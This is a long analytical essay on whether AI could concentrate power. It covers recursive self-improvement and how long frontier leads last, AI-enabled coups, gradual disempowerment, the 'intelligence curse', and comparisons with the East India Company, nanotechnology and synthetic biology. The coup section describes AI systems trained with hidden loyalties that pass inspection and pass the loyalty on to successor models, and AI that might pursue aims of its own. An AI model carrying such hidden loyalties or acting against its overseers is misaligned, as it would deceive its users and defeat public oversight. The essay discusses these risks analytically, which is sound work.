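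SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. On this view, a short lag can mean only that everyone has had time to copy the last big idea. A lead would become permanent only if rivals could no longer work out the leader's methods, or if new ideas arrived faster than rivals could copy them.

### The falling cost of yesterday's frontier

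Followers also benefit because any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. A common estimate is that it falls by a factor of three each year, though estimates range from 1.5 to 10. At a factor of three, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later, even if chips did not get cheaper.

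Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks well enough and can cost up to 50 times less than the leading ones. A company therefore cannot charge monopoly prices for long once others can supply the same ability.

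Cheap older models do not remove a leader's advantage in anything that depends on being better than an opponent, such as finding flaws in software before the other side repairs them. But a follower several months behind may still be able to do serious damage to the leader, even if it cannot win such a race. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

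### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most of the figures on AI-assisted research come from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to a summary of the report in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, and code output per person has risen eight-fold. Research progress may not have risen as much, since some of the code may be unnecessary and writing code was never the only thing that slowed researchers down.

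Anthropic tried a more direct measure in a September post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, used OpenAI's data to report that the company's researchers get 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every eight-hour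 shift, at a cost of up to $2.5 million per researcher a year. At that price, the research loop favours companies with a lot of money and computing power, and a university would find it hard to copy even with the same model.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, asked how strong the loop would need to be for progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In simplified form, their condition is

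return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on the product of three factors. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The other two are how much research effort rises when AI improves, and how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to faster improvement. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips. Fully automating research would not guarantee a product above 1, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

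Cunningham and colleagues find that, for this condition to hold, a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual effect at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The loop therefore has roughly 60% of the strength it would need. They add that the effect has been growing and could reach the threshold soon.

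Two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They describe several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still help a leader. If the 9% gain per point held over a wide range, a developer whose tools were 8 points better, the average gap between closed and open-weight models, would do research about twice as productively (1.09^8 ≈ 2). A rival that could rent the leader's public model would be at a much smaller disadvantage. Between August 2025 and April 2026 the top score rose by about 1.3 points a month, so a developer that used each new model privately for two months would be about 25% more productive than a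 rival using the newest public one. A rival with more chips or a better idea could still overcome this advantage.

In another feedback loop, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual AI companies. This loop depends much less on whether AI can do research. Combined with the high fixed costs of training, it is a stronger reason than automated research to expect today's leading group to stay ahead of outsiders. It does not favour one member of the group over another unless their revenues diverge.

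The time each cycle takes also limits how far a leader can get ahead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Training and testing a model takes weeks or months, so the generation time could stop falling well before it gets close to zero. If a generation takes four months, a follower four months behind is one generation behind. If AI cut the generation time to two weeks, the same follower would be about eight generations behind.

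Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion soon. The AI Futures Project subtitled its November 2026 forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, alongside the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Pachocki's and Clark's involvement shows that people inside the laboratories share the concern with the industry's critics, but it does not show how likely an explosion is.

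### Making a temporary lead permanent

A leader could also stay ahead by acquiring things that rivals cannot copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company or country at the frontier might buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power plants before others saw their value, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or influence regulation in its favour. It might also occupy areas that nobody owns, for example by building solar farms on the high seas. A rival with an equally good model might then be unable to catch up.

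Most of these plans take years, while the leads on record have lasted weeks or months, so they would require either a much longer lead or a technology that let the leader build and buy far faster than companies can today. A leader might also choose to give up some of its advantage. Pachocki wrote in September that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons (reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). A laboratory that slowed down alone would let its rivals catch up. If the leaders slowed down together, they could keep their order but lose some of their lead over everyone else, unless the companies behind them slowed down too.

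## How AI could let a small group rule without wide support

A company or government that kept its lead in AI would still have to overcome opposition. Until now, that has required the help of many people, including soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers. The third step of the argument is that AI could do enough of this work to make their help unnecessary.

### Why rulers need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep a state working roughly in their interest both explicitly, through votes and public pressure, and implicitly, because the state needs their labour, taxes and military service. The paper suggests that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it. It cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states' need for their citizens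 pushed them towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Dictators depend on fewer people than elected leaders do, but even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces. Those forces can overthrow the government, stand aside while others do, or refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

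A simple calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose that an illegal order needs the cooperation of n people, and that each of them obeys with probability p, whatever the others do. Then

chance that everyone obeys = pⁿ

If each person independently has a 95% chance of obeying, an order that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of being carried out, and an order that needs five has about a 77% chance. In practice, people influence one another. A soldier is more likely to refuse if he expects his comrades to refuse too, and a ruler can replace a few objectors. But a plot with five members also has fewer people who might warn a journalist or a judge.

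This protection has often failed. Stalin found enough willing police, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years. People who are hard to replace have leverage over a ruler only if they can act together, which is why dictators put so much effort into keeping them apart. AI would therefore weaken a check that has never been reliable. K. Eric Drexler made a version of this argument about molecular nanotechnology in 1986, before modern AI.

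### Seizing power with few helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three things that would make a deliberate seizure of power easier.

- **Loyal AI workforces.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He could do this openly and call it modernisation.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone with control over how a system is trained could make it appear to serve its users while it secretly served him. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
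- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep to themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Replacing workers with loyal AI systems removes the people who might refuse to cooperate. Hidden loyalties let a system pass inspection, because inspectors would not know whom it really served. Exclusive access to advanced AI lets a group overcome its rivals, and it is the only one of the three that requires a large lead in AI. A president with a large automated police force, for example, would need only an ordinary model.

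In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that an autocracy run with AI would not have that limit. He fears four uses of AI most. Armed drones could defeat other armies and suppress dissent at home. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personalised propaganda could shape people's opinions over years, and AI advisers could plan how to combine the other three.

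Some of these fears have more evidence behind them than others. Drones are already used in combat in Ukraine, although people still direct most of them, and governments already use AI for surveillance. Amodei bases his concern about AI propaganda on people's current emotional attachments to chatbots and a guess about what much stronger models could do with such attachments. If he were right, a ruler could also govern without force, because people would no longer want to disobey.

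Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Then come democracies with leading AI industries, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, but warns that because these tools need so few operators, they could be used to bypass the rules that stop an army or intelligence service from turning on its own population. The ranking suits an American company that competes with Chinese ones and sells to the US government, though it also covers that government. Anthropic has also acted on the worry, with some harm to its own interests. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) reports that the company has been in open conflict with the US Department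 of Defense over its refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's refusal resembles an officer's refusal of an order, but it protects the public much less. Thousands of officers can each refuse, whereas a government turned down by one supplier can use another. OpenAI, for example, has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Anyone planning a coup would have opponents with their own AI. The leading model has rarely stayed ahead for more than a few months, so courts, newspapers, opposition parties and foreign governments could use systems nearly as good to find suspicious orders or defend their networks. This is a good objection to a plan that relies on exclusive access to AI, but it is weaker when the plotter commands weapons such as drones, which a newspaper would lack even if it had an equally capable model.

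Central banks, regional governments and trading partners would also have to decide whether to deal with the new rulers. Amodei concedes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that most of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or look very suspicious. A president who already commands the army would arouse less suspicion, and could automate it gradually through lawful contracts. A power grab from inside a government is therefore more plausible than one by a company acting alone. Before the army is automated, legislatures could require safeguards, such as systems that refuse unlawful orders.

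A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems. Replacing human staff with AI would remove people who could stop him, but also people who could stop the AI if it misunderstood him, followed someone else's hidden instructions or pursued aims of its own. Developers cannot yet prove that a model will obey one person in a situation its training never covered, and a coup is hard to rehearse. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control to the AI, leaving the public no better off than if he had succeeded.

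### Facial recognition and protest in China

No state yet runs largely on AI, so the evidence concerns much more limited tools. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities control unrest, and whether their purchases help the companies that make it. The study matched local episodes of unrest with contracts from local public security agencies and registrations of new software. According to ScienceBlog, the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

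Police in places that had unrest later bought more facial recognition software. Purchases rose only slightly just before an episode and much more in the quarter after it, which suggests that police were responding to the unrest. Something else, such as fast local growth, might still have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest that came from the weather, and the results were similar. Weather affects whether people gather in the street, but it gives police no obvious reason to buy software.

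Testing whether the technology works was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead used changes in the weather. They found that weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI than in others. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect how rich or modern a prefecture was.

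Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is direct but modest evidence for the argument from dependence. The state still needed people, but fewer of them, and staff who identify protesters on a screen don't have to decide whether to hit them.

Beraja and colleagues also found that repression and innovation reinforced each other. They called a contract politically motivated if a public security agency issued it in a prefecture where unrest in the previous quarter had been above the median. Two years after its first such contract, a company was producing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting, and other AI companies did not seem to suffer. Police demand can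 thus help fund an industry that sells newer tools to police at home and to governments abroad.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They measure unrest using a database of events in news reports, so if the best-equipped police were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. The data also end before the release of ChatGPT. Most importantly, the study shows AI strengthening a regime with a wide base, so it does not show that a small group could rule without one. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and had a huge police force before it bought facial recognition technology.

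### Whether AI revenue would work like oil revenue

In The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI did nearly all the work, the first reason would disappear.

Suppose a government spends $10,000 on educating a child, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $15,000. If AI takes most skilled jobs and the same education adds only $10,000 to earnings, the government gets back $3,000 and loses $7,000. It may still pay for the education because voters want it or ministers believe in it. The argument depends on how much expected revenue determines what governments spend money on.

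Drago and Laine look for an answer in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Many of them have done worse than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that can sell oil without educating or consulting its citizens has less reason to do either.

Resource-rich autocracies differ, however, in how much they spend on their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and the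 rate fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt and tend to keep the money when they don't.

Their explanation suggests that the curse is not automatic, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Drago and Laine reply that better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would remove the threat that made a bargain like Oman's worthwhile.

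Statistical studies conflict on whether oil harms democracy. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway, the usual example, had a working democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, including the years before they produced oil, and found no general tendency for resources to cause dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined that work in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

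If Andersen and Ross are right, the deciding factor is whether AI profits go straight to the government. At present they go to private companies, which governments have to tax like any others. A state that nationalised its AI industry would be much more like an oil state. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or nationalise. They could lose income tax as jobs disappeared while the profits went abroad, which would leave their governments poorer and not independent.

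Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because producing it and running the country still take people. They suggest watching government revenue for early signs of the problem, and say the curse is taking hold when AI supplies a share comparable to that of oil in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. But Norway already meets this threshold with oil and is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so revenue sources would be of little use as a warning without some measure of how well voters and courts can restrain the government.

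The countries with the largest AI industries also differ from most oil states. The United States already has a varied economy, old institutions and an electorate used to voting governments out, the features that seem to have protected Norway. China has a varied economy but no free elections.

Private fortunes could reduce voters' power even where institutions survive. Amodei treats extreme wealth as a danger separate from a seizure of power. He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the whole population, and that this arrangement could fail if most people lost that leverage while a few owners gained enormous influence. Money already plays a large role in American elections. The economist Paul Krugman cites a New York Times analysis that found 300 billionaires supplied 19% of political contributions in 2024. However, the figure measures spending rather than influence,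 and opposing donors may partly offset one another.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine companies and governments handing work to AI for ordinary reasons. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster competitor. A country that relies on human officials and soldiers fears falling behind its rivals. AI administrators also appeal to ministers because they cost less, do not take bribes and do not build power bases of their own.

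For some time, this might bring less crime, higher tax revenue and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what the law was, draft new laws and carry them out. Citizens would have little they could withhold to put pressure on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", in which people may remain comfortable but decide less and less. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

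This version differs from the others in who ends up with power. A few owners might hold it for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider a world in which so many decisions pass to AI systems that no human group is in charge. Strictly speaking, that would be a loss of human power rather than a concentration of it. A rule that stopped any one person from controlling the systems would not prevent that loss.

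Voters might notice and object while their votes still counted, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing one means of resistance could weaken the others. Companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on shaping public opinion and blocking laws that would protect workers, much like the firms in Luigi Zingales's account of market power. This is plausible, but it requires the people harmed by automation to keep losing at every stage. Mass unemployment would be hard to hide, and people who still had votes and savings would have strong reason to use them early.

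The historical record also fits imperfectly with the theory that political influence depends on economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe workers' share of the American economy as stable at around 60% for more than a century. By the measure Michael Barr used, it has been falling since the early 2000s, yet Americans can still vote out their government. Either political influence follows economic leverage only after a long delay, or other things, such as courts, parties and habit, sustain it more than the theory assumes.

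*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. If millions of households lost their incomes, however, demand for many products would fall, and strikes, riots or hostile governments might delay the building of data centres. Progress could then stall while AI still needed people, who would keep some of their bargaining power.

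In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these scenarios move too fast. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories that bought electric motors gained little for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. Regulation and the need for testing slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades. They also distinguish a system's capability from the power that people choose to give it.

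Even people who expect fast progress allow for some delay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, although AI more capable than everyone might arrive in one or two. On his timeline, AI might be able to do a job several years before it replaces the people doing it. Entry-level office work is also much easier to hand over to AI than the work of a court or a tax authority.

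Slow adoption most weakens the arguments that depend on change across a whole economy. Taxpayers keep their leverage as long as most revenue comes from their work, so the intelligence curse could not take hold until automation had spread very widely. Gradual disempowerment would also be delayed, though it could still reach the same outcome in forty years instead of ten. A coup requires far less automation, because the plotter has to replace only the people who could stop him, perhaps those in a presidential guard, a communications network and part of an air force. Armies can also adopt new technology quickly when they have to, as both sides in Ukraine did with drones.

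### The East India Company comparison

A company has ruled before. In his Bloomberg column, republished by The Star, Gautam Mukunda compares today's AI companies with the British East India Company. It was founded by royal charter in 1600 as a trading business, and later minted coins, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It raised those taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

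No AI company has soldiers, tax collectors or courts. Mukunda acknowledges the missing army but suggests that drones might make one unnecessary, and he notes that OpenAI works with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones. But selling software to an army is very different from commanding it. The Company could use force when a local ruler refused its terms, whereas an AI company whose customers refused to pay would have to stop the service and go to court. A government that wanted to close the AI company's data centres could send the police.

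The comparison works better for political influence. Nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned the Company's stock or were paid by it. In 2026, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary in New York. Different companies and executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda argues that the spending may still have achieved something, because every American politician now knows what could happen if they oppose the industry. He may be right, but a single race that the bill's opponents lost is weak evidence that politicians are afraid. Common Dreams reports that political groups working for crypto, AI and pro-Israel donors had spent more than $180 million on the year's elections, but it does not say how much of that was AI money.

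The political scientist Allison Stanger has applied the comparison to Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which gained access to many federal agencies in 2025. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises her view that the department quickly repeated what the Company had done gradually in India. But Musk's team had this access because the president granted it, and he could take it away. That makes the case closer to a private group using a state's power than to a company with power of its own.

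Geography also limits the comparison. The Company conquered territory thousands of miles from London, where the Mughal Empire was breaking up and no government was strong enough to stop it. The leading AI companies have their headquarters and most of their data centres inside the United States, whose government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign customers in June. A small country that ran its hospitals and ministries on one American company's models would be closer to Bengal's position, though it would have to worry about both the company and the US government.

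DT Next notes that Britain took decades to bring the Company under control, even with an attempt to impeach Warren Hastings, its head in India. The Company depended on soldiers, most of them Indians recruited from the population it ruled, and in 1857 many of them mutinied. The rebellion that followed led the British government to take over the Company's territory and army. A company that ruled with machines instead of soldiers would not face such a mutiny.

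## The argument applied to synthetic biology and nanotechnology

Drexler's argument that rulers could stop needing their people comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular nanotechnology famous. He called the machines that would put molecules in place "assemblers", and those that would also copy themselves "replicators".

### Drexler's state without workers

Drexler observed that most people in a state work, are growing up to work, or are raising future workers, and that most workers make, move or grow things. Assemblers could do this work. Advanced AI, which he expected to develop alongside them, could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A government with both could prosper while discarding anyone it chose.

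Drexler thought that what a state did once it no longer needed its people's work would depend on the state's purpose. A democracy that no longer needed taxpayers and clerks might let them do something else, but a state that existed to exploit its people would no longer have a reason to keep them alive. He pointed out that totalitarian governments had killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, even when they still needed workers.

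His argument also explains how one country could get far ahead. In his best-known example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After t seconds, the number of replicators is

N = 2^(t/1000)

A replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds doubles 36 times in ten hours, which gives over 68 billion replicators. Drexler used the example to show how an accident could become uncontrollable, but the same arithmetic applies to a race. If machines double in number every d days and a leader starts L days before its rival, the leader has 2^(L/d) times as many. Even if a factory took a week to copy itself, a country with a six-month lead would have 67 million factories by the time its rival had one.

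As with accelerating growth in AI, the advantage would shrink once materials, energy or space ran short. Drexler worried about what the leader could do before then, because a state with working assemblers might build a decisive military force faster than any state had before. He therefore wanted democracies to develop the technology first.

A passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the opposite view of how such factories would affect politics. If many countries had them, resources would no longer be scarce and nobody would need export markets, so states would have less to fight over. This is reasonable for conflicts over oil or trade, but it assumes that many countries would have the factories, and Drexler feared that only one would.

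### Joy's elite and his lone attacker

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a much wider audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine. The essay quotes a passage about a future in which machines do all the work and a "tiny elite" controls the large systems. The elite has better means of controlling everyone else and no longer needs their labour. It might exterminate the rest of the population, reduce their birth rate through propaganda, or keep them comfortable like domestic animals.

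The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy mainly feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, rather than concentrate power. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually required large organisations. He thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge. Self-replication made this worse, because a replicator can multiply while a bomb explodes only once. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and acknowledged that verifying compliance would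 take inspections on an unprecedented scale.

Kaczynski's elite and Joy's lone attacker could exist in the same world. In the passage, ordinary people may own small machines, such as cars and computers, while the elite controls the large ones. Someone might be able to build a terrible weapon at home and still have no say in how the country is run.

### The ETC Group on the ownership of matter

*The Big Down* (2003), by the ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Winnipeg, was more concerned with companies than with rulers or terrorists. The group used "atomtechnology" to cover everything from nanoparticles in cosmetics to Drexler's assemblers. It argued that whoever controlled the manipulation of atoms could gain monopolies over materials every industry needs and processes living things depend on.

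Its evidence was mostly about patents and equipment. The number of American patents mentioning "nano" had risen from about 60 in the late 1980s to nearly 445 in 2001. Large companies were building their own expertise from the start, which they had not done with biotechnology, and they faced fewer legal obstacles because they were not trying to patent living things. A single firm, Veeco, had almost 90% of the world market for high-resolution atomic force microscopes, which researchers use to examine and move very small structures.

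The ETC Group also argued that new technology had enriched its owners and impoverished many others in Renaissance Italy, industrial Britain and the United States. For example, young military recruits in several industrialising countries became shorter on average, and their height took up to a century to recover. This history supports a fear of inequality more than a fear of unchecked rule, but the group had both. It warned that invisible robots receiving remote instructions could end dissent. It wanted molecular manufacturing halted, even in laboratories, until society had understood and assessed it.

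Corporate Watch's *What is nanotechnology?* counted more than 800 nano-related patents granted in 2003 and described them as new monopolies. One of its examples was the microscope IBM's scientists had used to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. It called the microscope IBM's own patented technology, but IBM had received its American patent in 1982, and the patent had expired by the time Corporate Watch was writing. A patent can slow competitors down and make a company rich, but it doesn't give the company ownership of the atoms. It covers a particular invention, usually for 20 years, and the owner has to publish how the invention works.

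Veeco also had less power than its market share suggests. A basic atomic force microscope cost about $175,000, which many universities could afford, and once Veeco had sold one, it could not control what the buyer did with it. By contrast, a company that provides AI over the internet can cut a customer off at any time. Companies with equal market shares can therefore have very different amounts of power, depending on whether their customers own the machines they use.

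### What the British academies found

Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, commissioned an independent study of nanotechnology in 2003, according to Physics World. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published it in 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. The academies deliberately used the plural because the activities called nanotechnology had nothing in common except their tiny scale. A thin coating, a drug particle and a hypothetical assembler raise different questions, so an argument about one may not apply to the others.

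The academies found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that machines like Drexler's were possible. The Royal Society considered the most urgent problem to be how little anyone knew about the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and it recommended research and controls on exposure. Regulators already had the tools to handle this much more ordinary danger.

They still took the concern about power seriously. They warned of three problems that could arise without an assembler: expensive new techniques could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, overly broad patents could hold back other researchers, and small, cheap sensors could make covert surveillance easier.

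Drexler changed his own position the same year. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported on a paper in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines and could be inherently safe. "Grey goo" was the popular name for runaway replicators that consume everything around them. Designing without replicators would prevent that accident but would not affect the argument about rulers, since a government could do without factory workers whether or not its molecular factories copied themselves. His co-author, Chris Phoenix, considered the mass production of powerful weapons a far more serious danger than grey goo.

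### What happened to the forecasts

Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. He also expected electronic circuits made from individual molecules to become enormously profitable within the decade, and the ETC Group repeated a prediction that nanofabricated circuits would take over the market for silicon chips, but silicon still dominates that market.

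The ETC Group expected the world market for nanotechnology to reach $1 trillion by 2015. Whether it did depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Lux Research put revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $731 billion in 2012, but this included the full price of goods that contained only a little nanomaterial. BCC Research used a narrower definition and put the market at about $26 billion in 2014.

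Scientists have not settled whether an assembler could be built. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that it would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in place. Drexler replied that living cells already build things with molecular machines. The chemist George Whitesides accepted this, but thought that imitating even the simplest cell would be a staggering achievement. Cells prove that molecular machines can exist in water, using a limited set of ingredients, but not that engineers could build a general-purpose factory on the same principle.

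The absence of assemblers is some evidence that they are impossible. Suppose that someone in 2000 thought there was a 50% chance that assemblers were possible and, if they were, a 50% chance that engineers would have built them by now. Since nobody has, that person should now put the chance that they are possible at

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.50) = 33%

The failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates for machines that nobody knows how to build. But it is almost no evidence of what a government would do with such a machine, because Drexler's claims about rulers have never been tested. Campaigners cannot take credit for preventing the danger, since no government adopted the halt that the ETC Group wanted. The same objection to forecasts applies to AI systems that do not yet exist, but much less to claims about AI products that millions of people already use.

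The ETC Group's warning was partly right, because control over very small structures did become concentrated. This happened in the chip industry, which had been shrinking its products for forty years, while the group was watching microscopes and patents on materials. The most advanced chips have features only nanometres across, and making them requires machines that only ASML sells.

### Who could control synthetic biology

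The ETC Group expected companies to use living cells as factories rather than wait for mechanical assemblers. In *Extreme Genetic Engineering* (2007), its report on synthetic biology, the group warned of broad patents on biological parts and whole artificial organisms, and it rejected the idea that scientists in the field should regulate themselves.

One of the ETC Group's main examples was artemisinin, a malaria drug that engineered yeast can help to make. It otherwise comes from a plant grown by thousands of small farmers, many of them in Africa and Asia. The group cited a warning from the Dutch Royal Tropical Institute that production would move to the factories of Western drug companies, which would gain control while farmers lost their income.

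The French company Sanofi opened such a factory in Italy in 2013. But the price of artemisinin from plants fell below $250 a kilogram, while Sanofi needed at least $350 to cover its costs. Sanofi made none in 2015 and then sold the factory. Control of a new production method brought it little power because farmers could supply the same molecule for less. Low prices hurt the farmers too, so the failure of the takeover doesn't show that they were secure. A company would have more power over a medicine that nobody could make any other way.

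Courts have also limited what can be patented. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could not patent a human gene merely by isolating it, though it allowed patents on some DNA made in a laboratory. Universities and companies have fought for more than a decade over patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Academic laboratories around the world have still used it, because the main patent owners let non-profit researchers use it for free.

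Control could also concentrate in DNA synthesis firms. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialists, who can make it more cheaply and reliably. A group of suppliers formed in 2009 to screen orders for dangerous sequences has said that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. That is enough for a few firms to decide who gets certain products. Their position is weaker than ASML's, however, because they compete, and a customer who dislikes one firm's prices can usually try another.

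Genetic data gives its owner more lasting control, since people cannot change their DNA as they would a password. The testing company 23andMe held the data of about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A non-profit led by its co-founder bought most of the business for $305 million, but customers had no vote on the buyer. They could ask the company to delete their data, though that did not protect anyone whose relatives' data remained in the database. By contrast, much of the genetic data that scientists use is in public databases that anyone can search.

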